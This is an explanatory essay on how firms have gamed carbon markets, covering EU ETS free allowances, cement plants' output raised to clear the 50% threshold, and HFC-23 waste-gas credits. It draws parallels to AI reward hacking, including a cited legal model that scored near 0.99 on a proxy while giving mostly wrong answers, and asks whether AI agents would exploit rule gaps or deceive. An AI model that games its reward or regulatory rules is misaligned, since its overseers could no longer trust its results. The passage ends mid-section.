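# How firms have gamed carbon markets, and what it suggests about AI agents under rules

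## How carbon markets work and what counts as gaming them

A carbon market trades certificates that each stand for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. Governments set up these markets to put a price on pollution, so that firms look for the cheapest way to cut it. There are two main kinds. In cap-and-trade, a government caps total emissions for a group of firms, and each firm must hand in one tradable permit, called an allowance, for every tonne it emits. In crediting, a project outside the cap earns a carbon credit, or offset, for each tonne of emissions it avoids or removes, for example by burning a landfill's methane or leaving a forest standing.

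Both kinds pay firms for meeting written rules, and firms have often collected the money while defeating the purpose of the rules. People who train AI systems know a similar problem, in which a system can learn to score well on a test without learning what the test was for. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as trading, filing reports or setting production. The similarity raises the question of whether they would treat market rules the way firms have.

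According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 carbon pricing policies, including carbon taxes as well as cap-and-trade, now cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. They raised more than $107 billion for governments in 2025. The European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) has covered power stations and heavy industry since 2005, and later added aviation and shipping. Based on figures in the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, the EU gave away allowances worth about €255 billion between 2013 and 2025.

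### Cap-and-trade

The German think tank adelphi explains the principle with two companies that each emit 5,000 tonnes a year. The government sets a cap of 9,000 tonnes, 10% below their joint total, and gives each company 4,500 allowances. Company A installs better technology, cuts its emissions to 4,000 tonnes and has 500 allowances to spare. Company B, whose cuts would be more expensive, buys the spare allowances and keeps emitting 5,000 tonnes. Total emissions come to 9,000 tonnes, the same as if each company had cut 500.

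Trading lowers the cost of making the same total cut. Suppose cutting emissions costs A €20 a tonne and B €60, and an allowance sells for €40 (these prices are invented). If each company had to cut 500 tonnes itself, A would spend €10,000 and B €30,000. With trading, A spends €20,000 to cut 1,000 tonnes and recovers all of it by selling B 500 allowances. Each company ends up €10,000 better off, and the total cost falls from €40,000 to €20,000.

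Governments either auction allowances or give them away. Giving them away is called free allocation, and it follows a formula based on past emissions, past output or an efficiency benchmark.

The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* describes the yearly routine. Before the monitoring period starts, a public authority approves the firm's plan for tracking its emissions. The firm then monitors its emissions and writes a report. An accredited outside verifier checks the report, and the firm files it by 31 March of the following year. By 30 September the firm must surrender enough allowances to cover its emissions through the Union Registry, an electronic ledger. A firm that falls short pays €100, rising with inflation, for each tonne it hasn't covered, and its name is made public.

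A cap applies to firms' actual emissions, which they measure directly or calculate from data such as fuel use. A report can be wrong or false, but there is a true figure that a determined inspector could get close to. Once the cap is in place, nobody needs to know what a firm would have emitted under other circumstances.

### Credits

Crediting does need to know that. The number of credits a project earns comes from a subtraction:

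$$\text{credits} = \text{baseline emissions} - \text{project emissions} - \text{leakage}$$

The baseline is the emissions that would have occurred without the project. Leakage is emissions that the project displaces elsewhere, as when loggers shut out of one forest move to the next. *Flaring or use of landfill gas*, a crediting method that the UN climate body (UNFCCC) put into force in October 2025, gives the formula in almost exactly this form. The method covers landfills that capture their methane and burn or use it.

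Suppose a landfill has a baseline of 100,000 tonnes and project emissions of 2,000 tonnes, mostly from running the equipment. The UN method sets leakage at a flat 0.5% of the baseline, or 500 tonnes, so the project earns 97,500 credits. If the baseline is set a fifth higher and project emissions stay the same, leakage rises to 600 tonnes and the project earns 117,400 credits. The extra 19,900 credits correspond to no additional cut in emissions. Issuing more credits than the tonnes a project avoided is called over-crediting, and it happens most easily through the baseline.

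The three terms differ widely in reliability. Project emissions are mostly measured, since operators meter electricity and fuel and use standard factors for things like truck journeys. Leakage is estimated, sometimes loosely. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 75 forest projects, which deducted on average 2.6% for displaced activity and 4.4% for market effects. A separate study of the forest sector put average leakage at 39.6%, with individual estimates from −10% to 100%. Nobody knows the right deduction for a given forest, but it is hard to see deductions so far below that average as cautious.

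The baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the project, so it cannot be observed. Some baselines require more assumptions than others. At a landfill, a meter can measure the methane that goes into the flare, and the developer assumes that this gas would otherwise have escaped, less a standard share (38.3% under a soil cover) that the soil would have broken down anyway. For a forest, the developer has to estimate how many hectares would have been cleared, where and when. A further test, additionality, asks whether the reduction would have happened without the credit revenue, which also cannot be observed. Under the UN rules described in UNFCCC's *UN Body agrees first methodology under Paris Agreement carbon market*, developers must show that the project would not be viable without that revenue.

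The UN's answer is to lower the baseline. UNFCCC's *Key Rules Agreed for Credible Climate Project Crediting under UN Carbon Market* (2025) gives the example of starting 10% below business as usual, with a further reduction of at least 1% over time. This helps against small errors but does less against a developer who can inflate the business-as-usual figure by 20%. If the true figure is 100 and the developer reports 120, the baseline starts at 108, which is still too high.

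The institutions on the two sides look much alike:

| Task | EU ETS | UN crediting under the Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the method | Public authority approves each firm's monitoring plan | Supervisory Body approves methods and registers projects |
| Report | The firm | The project developer |
| Verify | Accredited verifier | Accredited verifier |
| Issue | Governments, by auction or free allocation | Supervisory Body, at the developer's request |
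| Record | Union Registry | A registry that the Supervisory Body manages |

In the voluntary market, where companies buy credits by choice, private standard-setters such as Verra do the work of the Supervisory Body.

Sellers of allowances and credits face different incentives. A firm that sells an allowance gives up the right to emit a tonne, but a developer who sells a credit gives up no such right. The buyer of a credit gets a valid certificate whether or not the claimed one-tonne reduction is real, so neither has much reason to complain about a generous baseline. If a capped firm hands in a credit with no real reduction behind it instead of an allowance, total emissions rise above the cap.

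### Gaming, fraud, windfalls and error

There are four different ways a firm can make money from a carbon market without cutting emissions. They need different remedies, though people tend to call them all "cheating".

Gaming means keeping to the text of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, landfill operators can pump the liquid that drains from waste back through it, which makes the waste give off more methane. An operator who earns credits for each tonne of methane burned could do this to have more to burn. If the rules don't address this practice, it is gaming. But the UN landfill method excludes sites whose management changes in a way that raises methane output, unless the law requires the change, and verifiers must look for such changes at every check. Under that method, an operator who did this and hid it would be committing fraud. The act at the landfill is the same in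 both cases, so whether it counts as gaming depends on whether the rule-writers anticipated it.

Fraud means breaking a rule by deception. The operator types in flow-meter readings that no meter produced.

A firm can receive a windfall without changing what it does. In Mehling and Best's *Into the Trading Pit* (2026), a training game about carbon pricing, three firms can each make five units of a good, sell them at $10 apiece and emit one tonne per unit. Under a carbon tax of $5 a tonne, one firm finds it cheaper to clean up and earns $35, while the other two pay the tax and earn $25 each. The government then replaces the tax with emissions trading, with allowances priced at $5, and gives each firm two of them free. Every firm produces and emits exactly as much as before but earns $10 more, without breaking a rule or lying. A windfall starts to become gaming only when a firm changes its conduct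 to receive more free allowances.

Honest error is the hardest case to identify. Suppose a forest developer assumes in good faith that clearing will continue at its past rate, and then a new government starts enforcing the law and clearing falls across the whole region. The baseline turns out too high, and the project earns credits for trees that were never going to be cut down. West and colleagues argue that the methods for setting forest baselines left developers ample room for manipulation, and also that even a careful forecast cannot allow for changes that become visible only afterwards. Because manipulation and honest error can produce the same inflated baseline, over-crediting alone shows that a rule rewards the wrong thing but is little evidence of anyone's motives.

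Honest errors in baselines can produce too many credits on average, even if the baselines are too high as often as they are too low. If a method overstates the threat to half of all forests and understates it for the other half, the owners of the first half have more reason to sign up. Projects then receive too many credits overall, even if every developer follows the method faithfully. West and colleagues describe a version of this in which developers know more than certifiers about the real risk to a forest. A consistent bias toward too many credits therefore doesn't prove gaming. Proof requires evidence of what firms did in response to the rule, such as a change in output just after a payment begins.

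### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. When people use a measure as a target, it stops measuring well. In AI the corresponding failure is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its developers train or judge it by without doing what they meant the measure to capture. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as occurring when optimisation shifts a system towards outputs that raise a measurable proxy while lowering the true objective. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose proxy score settled near 0.99 while almost all its answers were wrong. The model had learned to write long, citation-heavy text that never committed to a conclusion, and the scoring did not penalise this.

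Carbon credits fit the notation fairly well. Let $\tilde{r}$ be the credits issued and $r^{\star}$ the tonnes of emissions avoided. If the landfill's original baseline was right, inflating it by a fifth gives $\Delta = -19{,}900$.

A market rule resembles a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, in that each rewards a measured outcome and leaves part of the intent unstated. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, start from the same parallel in their experiments on whether models find regulatory loopholes. In some research, the market rule and the reward function are the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon Market Simulation with Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained simulated firms whose reward was their income minus the cost of their labour, with a fine taken from their coins when they exceeded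 their allowances. Emissions affected these firms' reward only through their coins. A separate government agent's reward took total excess emissions into account.

Economists had a theory of this well before the AI field did. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a worker with several tasks shifts effort towards those the employer can measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. An agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and the weight it puts on quality $i$ is

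$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluator scores it} \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is how much the designer cares about the quality, $r_i$ is how much the evaluation rewards it, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation rather than the designer's own aims drives the agent. With $\lambda$ at one half and every $w_i$ and $r_i$ equal to 1, a scored quality has a weight of 1 and an unscored one a weight of one half. For any $\lambda$ above zero, the agent shifts effort away from what the evaluator doesn't score. The proof covers only this neglect and does not imply that the agent will hunt for loopholes or lie. The size of the effect depends on $\lambda$, which must be measured for each system.

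### What firms can tell us about AI agents

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from research on reward hacking that the gap between a proxy and the goal it stands for is a property of the proxy and does not depend on the optimiser's intent. If so, when one firm finds a gap in a rule, others can exploit the same gap. The history of carbon markets can therefore show which kinds of rule have gaps, how much money passed through them, and which designs held up when people tried to get round them.

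How firms behaved at a gap in the rules is a weaker guide to what an AI agent would do there. A firm receives the market's money directly. An AI agent is rewarded during training, which usually ends before its first trade, and what it does afterwards depends on its instructions and the habits it learned in training. An agent trained on trading profits is in a position much closer to the firm's than a general-purpose model asked to run a compliance desk. Firms also consist of people, some of whom balk at falsifying a meter reading or fear prison. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that legal penalties could steer AI agents as they steer corporations, since agents that need resources have something to lose. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which uses the law of agency to analyze AI, notes an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents in the common-law sense. For now, whoever owns or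 runs the system would pay the fine.

Evidence about firms therefore has to be combined with evidence about AI agents. The questions are whether an agent with an economic goal will find a known gap in a rule unprompted, whether it will stay within the rule's text or go on to deceive, and whether the penalties and checks that restrained firms will also restrain the agent.

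## Free allowances: surpluses, windfall profits and output raised to reach a threshold

When the EU ETS started in 2005, governments gave away almost all the allowances. *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) puts the total at more than 2.2 billion allowances a year, with about 60% going to power companies. Firms profited from the free allowances in three ways, of which only the third is clearly gaming. Many firms received more than they needed. Power companies charged their customers for allowances they had received for free. Later, cement companies raised output at half-idle plants to keep allowances that a new rule would otherwise have taken away.

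### Allocation by past emissions

The simplest formula for free allocation, which economists call grandfathering, gives each firm allowances equal to its emissions in an earlier reference year. Suppose two identical factories each emit 100,000 tonnes a year, and one of them cuts to 70,000 before the reference year. It then receives 70,000 allowances a year while the other receives 100,000. At €20 an allowance, the factory that made no cut gets allowances worth €600,000 more each year. It can also make the same cut later and sell the 30,000 allowances it no longer needs.

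Firms can't change their output or emissions in a reference year that has passed, but they can influence later allocations if the government picks a newer year next time. Sijm and colleagues pointed out that power producers who expected their current output or emissions to count towards later allocations had a reason to produce more now.

Firms could also lobby the people who wrote the allocation formula. Until 2012 each EU member state drew up its own national allocation plan. Marchioro's *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics* describes the French plan for 2008–2012, which combined each plant's 2005 emissions with a forecast of its sector's growth. An industry can argue for a higher forecast much more easily than for a higher measurement of past emissions. Marchioro cites earlier research that found excessive allocations under the national plans and raised concerns about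 the political influence of industrial groups. Governments also had a reason to be generous, since extra allowances helped local factories while any fall in the carbon price affected the whole EU. A firm that lobbies is trying to change the rule, so this isn't gaming, but it can lead to the same surplus.

### The surplus of 2005–2007

In spring 2006 governments published the first verified emissions figures, which were lower than traders had expected. The allowance price, then about €30, roughly halved within days, and during 2007 it fell almost to zero. It fell that far because traders saw that the market held more than enough allowances for all of 2005–2007, and firms could not carry spare ones over into the next trading period.

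Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, found that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3% below the allocation. That is a surplus of roughly 65 million a year on 2.2 billion allowances.

It is tempting to treat the whole surplus as over-allocation, meaning free allocation above what firms needed. But a firm also ends up with spare allowances if it cuts its emissions, which is what the scheme was for. To separate the two, one has to compare both the allocation and the actual emissions with business as usual (BAU), the emissions that firms would have produced without a carbon price:

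$$\underbrace{\text{allocation} - \text{emissions}}_{\text{surplus}} = \underbrace{(\text{allocation} - \text{BAU})}_{\text{over-allocation}} + \underbrace{(\text{BAU} - \text{emissions})}_{\text{abatement}}$$

If firms receive allowances for 100 tonnes of emissions and emit 97, they have a surplus of 3 whether or not they cut emissions. If they would have emitted 97 tonnes anyway, governments allocated 3 too many allowances and firms cut nothing. If they would have emitted 100, the allocation was exactly right and they cut 3 tonnes. If they would have emitted 102, the allocation was tight and they cut 5.

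So the dispute is about a number that nobody can observe, as with the baseline of a carbon credit. Without that number, a regulator can't tell whether a cap was generous. Ellerman and Buchner proposed a measure of over-allocation to help judge this. They also stressed that allowances had a significant price in 2005 and 2006, which gave firms a reason to cut emissions.

Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, estimated business-as-usual emissions for each member state from historical industrial data. They concluded that over-allocation and abatement both occurred. They also found under-allocation and "emissions inflation", meaning emissions above the estimated business-as-usual level. Firms that kept emissions high to earn a larger allocation later would produce this pattern, but so would an estimate that was too low for that country,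 so emissions inflation is weak evidence of gaming.

It seems fairly safe to say that governments gave away too many allowances in 2005–2007 and that firms made some real cuts in emissions. How much each contributed to the surplus remains uncertain. Generous forecasts and successful lobbying are enough to explain most of the over-allocation.

### Why power companies charged for free permits

A typical coal power station emits about 0.85 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity. At €20 an allowance, that uses up €17 of allowances. The owner could leave the station idle and sell them instead, so running it is only worthwhile if the electricity price covers the €17 as well as fuel and other running costs. This opportunity cost is the same whether the owner bought the allowances or got them free. For an efficient gas-fired power station, which emits about 0.48 tonnes per megawatt-hour,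 it is €9.60.

The effect on customers' bills depends on which station sets the price. In a competitive market, that is the most expensive station needed to meet demand in a given hour. If it burns coal, the price of all electricity sold in that hour rises by up to €17, including electricity from nuclear plants, which need no allowances.

Sijm and colleagues estimated how much of the carbon cost reached electricity prices in Germany and the Netherlands. They subtracted fuel costs from the price of power contracts for delivery the following year, then measured how the remainder moved with the allowance price during 2005.

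| Market | Hours | Assumed price-setting fuel | Share of carbon cost passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Peak | Coal | 117% |
| Germany | Off-peak | Coal | 60% |
| Netherlands | Peak | Gas | 78% |
| Netherlands | Off-peak | Coal | 80% |

A figure above 100% is probably too high. Gas prices rose during 2005, and gas-fired power stations set the electricity price in some German peak hours, so the method wrongly attributes part of the effect of higher gas prices to carbon costs. Sijm and colleagues summarise the range as 60–100%.

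Sijm and colleagues also estimated profits with a model of the power market in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. With allowances at €20 each and companies getting 90% of what they needed free, the free allowances added between €5.3 billion and €7.7 billion to profits. When the model assumed perfect competition and no change in demand, higher electricity prices alone added a further €5.9 billion, which companies would have gained even if they had bought every allowance. This second gain disappeared when the model let large producers use their market power. The model is static and ignores new investment, so the researchers offer these numbers only as orders of magnitude.

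The companies didn't change their output or their reports to get more allowances. They would have charged the same if they had bought the allowances at auction, and higher prices for carbon-intensive power are part of how a carbon price works. Many people still saw the practice as cheating, and in September 2005 it became a public controversy in Germany. Sijm and colleagues found that generators grew more cautious for a while before defending it openly. The profits were a windfall, because governments had given the allowances away, largely to win the support of big emitters by protecting their profits, and had given far more than that required. The remedy was to stop giving them away, and since 2013 most power companies have had to buy their allowances.

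A power company that produces more today to earn a bigger allocation of free allowances later has a reason to leave part of the carbon cost out of its price, so this kind of gaming would have made electricity cheaper. Sijm and colleagues list this incentive among the possible explanations for carbon cost pass-through below 100%.

### Cement plants and the 50% line

The best-documented case of gaming free allowances is in the cement industry. Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, studied how cement companies reacted to a rule that took effect in 2013. Cement makers heat limestone and other minerals in a kiln to produce clinker, then grind it and blend it with other materials. Making clinker causes most of the emissions, and the EU allocates free allowances per tonne of clinker.

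The financial crisis had cut demand for cement by half or more in several countries. Under an allocation fixed by history, a plant that had almost stopped working would still collect its full allowances and could sell them. To prevent this, the EU made the allocation depend partly on recent output. For 2013 the formula was

$$A_{2013} = 0.9427 \times 0.766 \times H \times f$$

Here $H$ is the plant's historical output of clinker, taken as its median year in 2005–2008 or in 2009–2010, whichever was higher. The figure 0.766 is the benchmark, in allowances per tonne of clinker, and 0.9427 is a factor that scaled down every industrial plant's allocation to fit the total available. The last term, $f$, depends on the plant's output $q$ in 2012:

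$$f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \ge 0.5H \\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.25H \le q < 0.5H \\ 0.25 & \text{if } 0.1H \le q < 0.25H \\ 0 & \text{if } q < 0.1H \end{cases}$$

A plant at 50% of its historical output kept everything, and a plant at 49% lost half.

Consider an invented plant with a historical output of 1 million tonnes, which emits 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker. Its full allocation is about 722,000 allowances, and below the 50% line it gets 361,000. Suppose it could sell 480,000 tonnes in the normal way. By making another 20,000 tonnes it gains 361,000 allowances, and it needs 16,000 of them to cover the extra emissions. At €8 an allowance, roughly the price in 2012, the remaining 345,000 are worth €2.76 million, or €138 for each extra tonne of clinker. The gain shrinks quickly for plants further from the line:

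| Normal output, share of historical | Extra clinker to reach 50% | Allowances gained | Needed for extra emissions | Net gain | Net gain per extra tonne at €8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 20,000 t | 361,000 | 16,000 | 345,000 | €138 |
| 40% | 100,000 t | 361,000 | 80,000 | 281,000 | €22 |
| 30% | 200,000 t | 361,000 | 160,000 | 201,000 | €8 |

The last column shows how much the company can afford to lose on each extra tonne. Branger and colleagues cite a cost of roughly €20 a tonne for shipping clinker from Alexandria to Rotterdam. A plant at 48% could pay that several times over, but one at 30% could not pay it even once. The calculation needs only the published rule and the plant's own figures, so any manager, or an AI agent in the manager's place, could do it.

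#### Estimating normal output

To find out whether companies did this, Branger and colleagues needed to know what each of 246 clinker plants produced in 2012 and what it would have produced without the thresholds. Plants don't publish their output, but the EU publishes their emissions, which follow clinker production closely. The researchers divided each plant's 2012 emissions by its historical emissions, then checked the result against the plant's 2013 allocation, which shows which side of each threshold it was on.

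To estimate normal output, they fitted a statistical model to data from 2008–2011, before the rule could affect anyone. The model predicts changes in a plant's output from national cement consumption and GDP, and from the plant's size, carbon intensity and distance from the coast. When national consumption fell by 10%, a plant's output typically fell by about 8%. They then ran the model 10,000 times on 2012 conditions, with random errors, to get a range of estimates.

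The model explains only about a fifth of the variation in plants' output, so its prediction for a single plant is rough. The researchers also assumed that the thresholds didn't change how much cement customers bought or what they paid, because industry executives said in interviews that they had not passed carbon costs on to customers. The executives feared losing their free allowances, damaging client relationships and attracting the attention of competition authorities.

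#### What happened in 2012

Branger and colleagues estimate that the thresholds led to 6.4 million tonnes of excess clinker in 2012, about 5% of EU output, and 5.8 million tonnes of extra CO2. The 95% intervals are wide, from 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes for clinker and 2.2 to 9.1 million for CO2, but neither includes zero.

Nearly all of the extra output came from countries where demand had collapsed. Companies made 3.5 million tonnes (28%) more than the model predicts in Spain and 2.0 million tonnes (56%) more in Greece. For countries with moderate demand, the estimate is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this if the thresholds were the cause, since few plants in those countries were near the 50% threshold.

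In the low-demand countries, an unusual number of plants ended the year just above the 25% and 50% thresholds. By the model's estimate, 50 of the 117 plants there should have lost allowances, but only 20 did.

Some companies moved production between plants. One Spanish company's three plants emitted 42%, 57% and 68% of their historical levels in 2011, and 50%, 46% and 56% in 2012. The 50% output threshold corresponds to about 45% of historical emissions, because companies with several kilns tend to shut the dirtiest first. All three plants were therefore above the threshold in 2012, though one only narrowly.

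Companies that raised total output, rather than just moving production around, had excess clinker to export, use or store. Net clinker exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012, mainly to Latin America and Africa. Much of that increase would have happened anyway as home demand fell. Branger and colleagues attribute 1.6 million tonnes of clinker exports to the thresholds, plus 1.7 million tonnes contained in exported cement. They attribute the other 3.9 million tonnes of excess clinker to cement made with a higher share of it, though companies may have stockpiled some. Clinker's share of Spanish cement rose from 76% to 82%, after years in which the industry had been replacing clinker with lower-carbon materials such as slag.

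This is much stronger evidence of gaming than a surplus alone. Output changed just when the payment began, and changed most where the payment was largest. Company executives interviewed for an earlier study also consistently confirmed the practice. The companies produced real clinker and followed the text of the rule, so there is no sign of fraud.

The 5.8 million tonnes may not have raised total emissions under the cap in the long run, because cement companies had to hand in allowances for them that other firms could then not use. But the companies burned fuel and shipped clinker across oceans to earn a subsidy, and they made European cement more carbon-intensive.

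### Did the thresholds do more harm than good?

Even with the gaming, the thresholds reduced over-allocation. Branger and colleagues compared what the same plants would have received under four arrangements, in millions of allowances for 2013:

| Arrangement | All plants | Low-demand countries | Spain | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only, no thresholds | 144.5 | 74.5 | 23.6 | 8.7 |
| Thresholds, if nobody had gamed them | 123.2 | 55.1 | 14.9 | 4.3 |
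| Thresholds, as they worked out | 138.1 | 68.4 | 20.7 | 7.3 |
| Output-based allocation | 98.2 | 36.1 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Branger and colleagues estimate that the thresholds cut the total free allocation by 4%. Without gaming, they would have cut it by about 15%, so companies undid roughly 70% of the intended reduction. Output-based allocation would have cut it by 32%. The gaming was worth up to about €71 million to the companies, before the costs of shipping, discounts and extra clinker in the cement.

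Under output-based allocation, a plant receives allowances in proportion to its output the year before, rather than in steps. With the 2013 figures, each extra tonne of clinker would earn the plant 0.72 allowances. The hypothetical plant needs 0.8 to cover the emissions from that tonne, so it would lose a little by producing more than it can sell. A plant would gain only if it emitted less per tonne than the adjusted benchmark, and the gain would be small.

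Adding more thresholds, such as 60% and 70%, might lead more plants to raise output artificially, because more of them would be close to a threshold. A higher carbon price also strengthens the incentive to do this, and the 2012 price of €8 was low.

Output-based allocation also has drawbacks. It subsidises production, so the price of cement barely reflects its carbon emissions and builders have little reason to use less cement. The number of free allowances also grows with output, with no fixed limit. The comparison in the table omits the first effect because it assumes the same cement sales and prices under every arrangement. Branger and colleagues acknowledge that standard economic theory would predict differences. They still prefer output-based allocation to thresholds for cement, but consider full auctioning with a carbon charge at the border better than either.

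### Benchmarks and recent output

In 2013 the EU introduced benchmarks, which ended the practice of giving plants more free allowances because they had polluted more in the past. A benchmark sets the allowances per tonne of product according to the cleanest 10% of plants making it, so the two factories in the earlier example would now get the same allocation if they made the same amount. Marchioro found that French plants facing larger cuts in free allowances under the new system reduced their emissions more than others in the same activity. At least a third of that reduction came from plants closing or from companies moving production to other sites. The plants that closed tended to be furthest from the benchmark.

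Regulators must still choose which product a benchmark applies to. According to Branger and colleagues, a clinker benchmark gives companies no reward for using less clinker in their cement, while a cement benchmark lets them import clinker and collect allowances for emissions that happened elsewhere. California avoids the worst of both problems by crediting both clinker and the minerals that replace part of it. The EU has kept its clinker benchmark but extended it to alternative binders in 2024.

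In 2021 the EU replaced the 50, 25 and 10% steps. Regulators now adjust a plant's allocation when its average output over two years differs from the historical level by 15% or more (López Hernández, 2026, *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*). Although this rule tracks output far better than the old one, and a two-year average is harder to manipulate than a single year's output, adjustments still depend on crossing a threshold.

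With the current clinker benchmark of 0.656, and assuming that the adjustment matches the fall in output, the invented plant would lose 16% of its allowances, or about 105,000 a year, at 84% of historical output, but none at 86%. Raising output from 84% to 86% takes 20,000 extra tonnes of clinker a year and 16,000 allowances to cover the emissions, so the plant gains about 89,000 allowances, a quarter of what it gained from the same extra output at the old 50% threshold.

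Allowances have become much more expensive, though. According to *Reaction* (2026), by the campaign group CAN Europe, the EU gave away nearly 500 million allowances in 2024, worth over €32 billion, or about €65 each. At that price the 89,000 allowances are worth €5.8 million, twice as much as the larger number was worth in 2012. We can't tell from 2012 data whether companies respond to the 15% line as they did to the 50% line.

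### The rules in 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) sets the clinker benchmark for 2026–2030 at 0.656. This is below the average for the cleanest 10% of plants in 2021 and 2022, which emitted 0.689 tonnes per tonne of clinker. The starting value fourteen years earlier was 0.766, so the average fell by about 0.72% a year. The Commission extends that trend to twenty years, which gives a benchmark 14.4% below the starting value.

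But the total cut over those twenty years can't exceed 50%, which in some cases leaves the benchmark far above what clean plants emit. The benchmark for heat, which covers processes without a product benchmark, is 31.2 allowances per terajoule. The cleanest 10% of plants emit only 7.2 tonnes per terajoule, so they get more than four times the allowances they need. This surplus involves no gaming, and it rewards firms that switched to cleaner heat.

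Plants that still burn fossil fuels see the same benchmark differently, because it is 34% lower than in 2021–2025. López Hernández describes a campaign against the new values during 2026, in which energy-intensive industries asked for a halt to further reductions and Italy, Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania wanted to keep the old values. The Commission adopted the lower values in June but promised a separate proposal to raise those for heat and fuel, citing the concerns of some industrial sectors. Industry as a whole was less exposed than this suggests, since Argus, which reports on energy markets, quoted a Commission estimate in May that free allowances would still cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average.

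The EU is due to end free allocation for some products, including cement, steel, aluminium, fertilisers and hydrogen. It originally justified free allocation for these sectors as protection against carbon leakage, the risk that production moves to countries without a carbon price. Since the start of 2026 it has been phasing in the carbon border adjustment mechanism, a charge on the carbon in imports that addresses this risk directly. Under current law, these producers receive 97.5% of their benchmark allocation in 2026, 90% in 2028, 51.5% in 2030 and nothing from 2034. Free allocation has no end date in sectors the charge doesn't cover, such as refineries, glass and paper.

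The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), published in July, sets out a proposal to slow the phase-out of free allowances by extending it to 2038. ICAP, a forum of governments that run carbon markets, says producers would get back 15% of the phased-out allowances from 2028. A separate proposal on heat and fuel would add free allowances worth €6 billion by 2030.

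In return, firms would have to invest the full value of their free allowances in cutting emissions within the EU. This condition could do a lot of good, but it brings back the problem of additionality, since a company could count spending on a furnace it was going to replace anyway. The conditions the EU adopted in 2023 are milder. For instance, a plant among the most carbon-intensive fifth for its product loses 20% of its free allowances unless it has an approved plan for reaching climate neutrality.

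Member states disagree about how strict to be. After ministers met in July, Makuch (2026), in *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul*, cited three diplomats as saying that the conditions were becoming the biggest point of friction. In September Peter Liese, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, published a draft that would increase free allocation, as the Commission's would, according to *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), a position paper from the campaign group Sandbag. After a compromise text leaked in November, environmental groups quoted in Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) warned that its concessions on free allowances and international credits could undermine the EU's 2040 climate target. The EU aims to reach agreement in the first quarter of 2027, and until then the 2034 end date stands.

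## Waste-gas credits: making more of a pollutant in order to be paid for destroying it

Because a threshold made it profitable, cement companies made clinker that few customers wanted. Some chemical companies had a stronger incentive of the same kind. They could earn more by destroying a waste gas than by selling the product it came from, so they gained by creating more of the gas.

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon. Making 100 tonnes of it usually creates 1.5 to 4 tonnes of a waste gas, HFC-23, which is a waste rate of 1.5% to 4%. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2.

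Factories can lower the waste rate by tuning the production process, which also gives them more HCFC-22 from the same materials. To cut emissions below about 1% of output, they need an incinerator that burns the HFC-23. Most producers in rich countries installed one without any credits, while those in developing countries released the gas into the air.

The protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave these producers a reason to stop. It issued credits to projects in developing countries, and richer countries and their companies could buy the credits and count them towards their own targets. Nineteen HFC-23 projects joined. By May 2011, according to the campaign group CDM Watch (2011), they had received 288 million credits, about half of all the CDM had issued.

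### More money from the waste than from the product

Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, worked out what a typical factory could earn. At a waste rate of 3%, each tonne of HCFC-22 comes with 0.03 tonnes of HFC-23, which earns

$$0.03 \times 11{,}700 = 351 \text{ credits}$$

At €10 each, these credits bring in €3,510. Destroying the gas costs about €90 per tonne of HCFC-22, including the cost of the incinerator, and the HCFC-22 itself sold for about €1,600 in late 2005. The factory therefore earned more than twice as much from the credits as from its product. China, which had most of the factories, took 65% of the credit revenue in tax. After paying the tax and destroying the gas, a factory there still kept about €1,140 per tonne of HCFC-22.

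Much of this money was a windfall. Wara puts the cost of destroying all of the developing world's HFC-23 at about $31 million a year. The 19 projects were expected to earn 81.8 million credits a year, worth about €820 million at €10 each. Buyers overpaid enormously, but a factory that burns HFC-23 it would otherwise have released has made a real cut in emissions, and overpaying for that cut doesn't raise them.

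A factory was gaming the system when it created HFC-23 that it would not otherwise have made, either by making more HCFC-22 or by letting the waste rate rise. Raising the waste rate from 2% to 3% adds 117 credits, worth €1,170, per tonne of HCFC-22. Without credits, a manager would want the rate as low as possible, because HFC-23 uses up fluorine that could have gone into the product.

### Caps on output and waste

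The UN regulators saw the danger early, and by 2005 they had capped both quantities. Ignoring small deductions, a factory's credits for a year were

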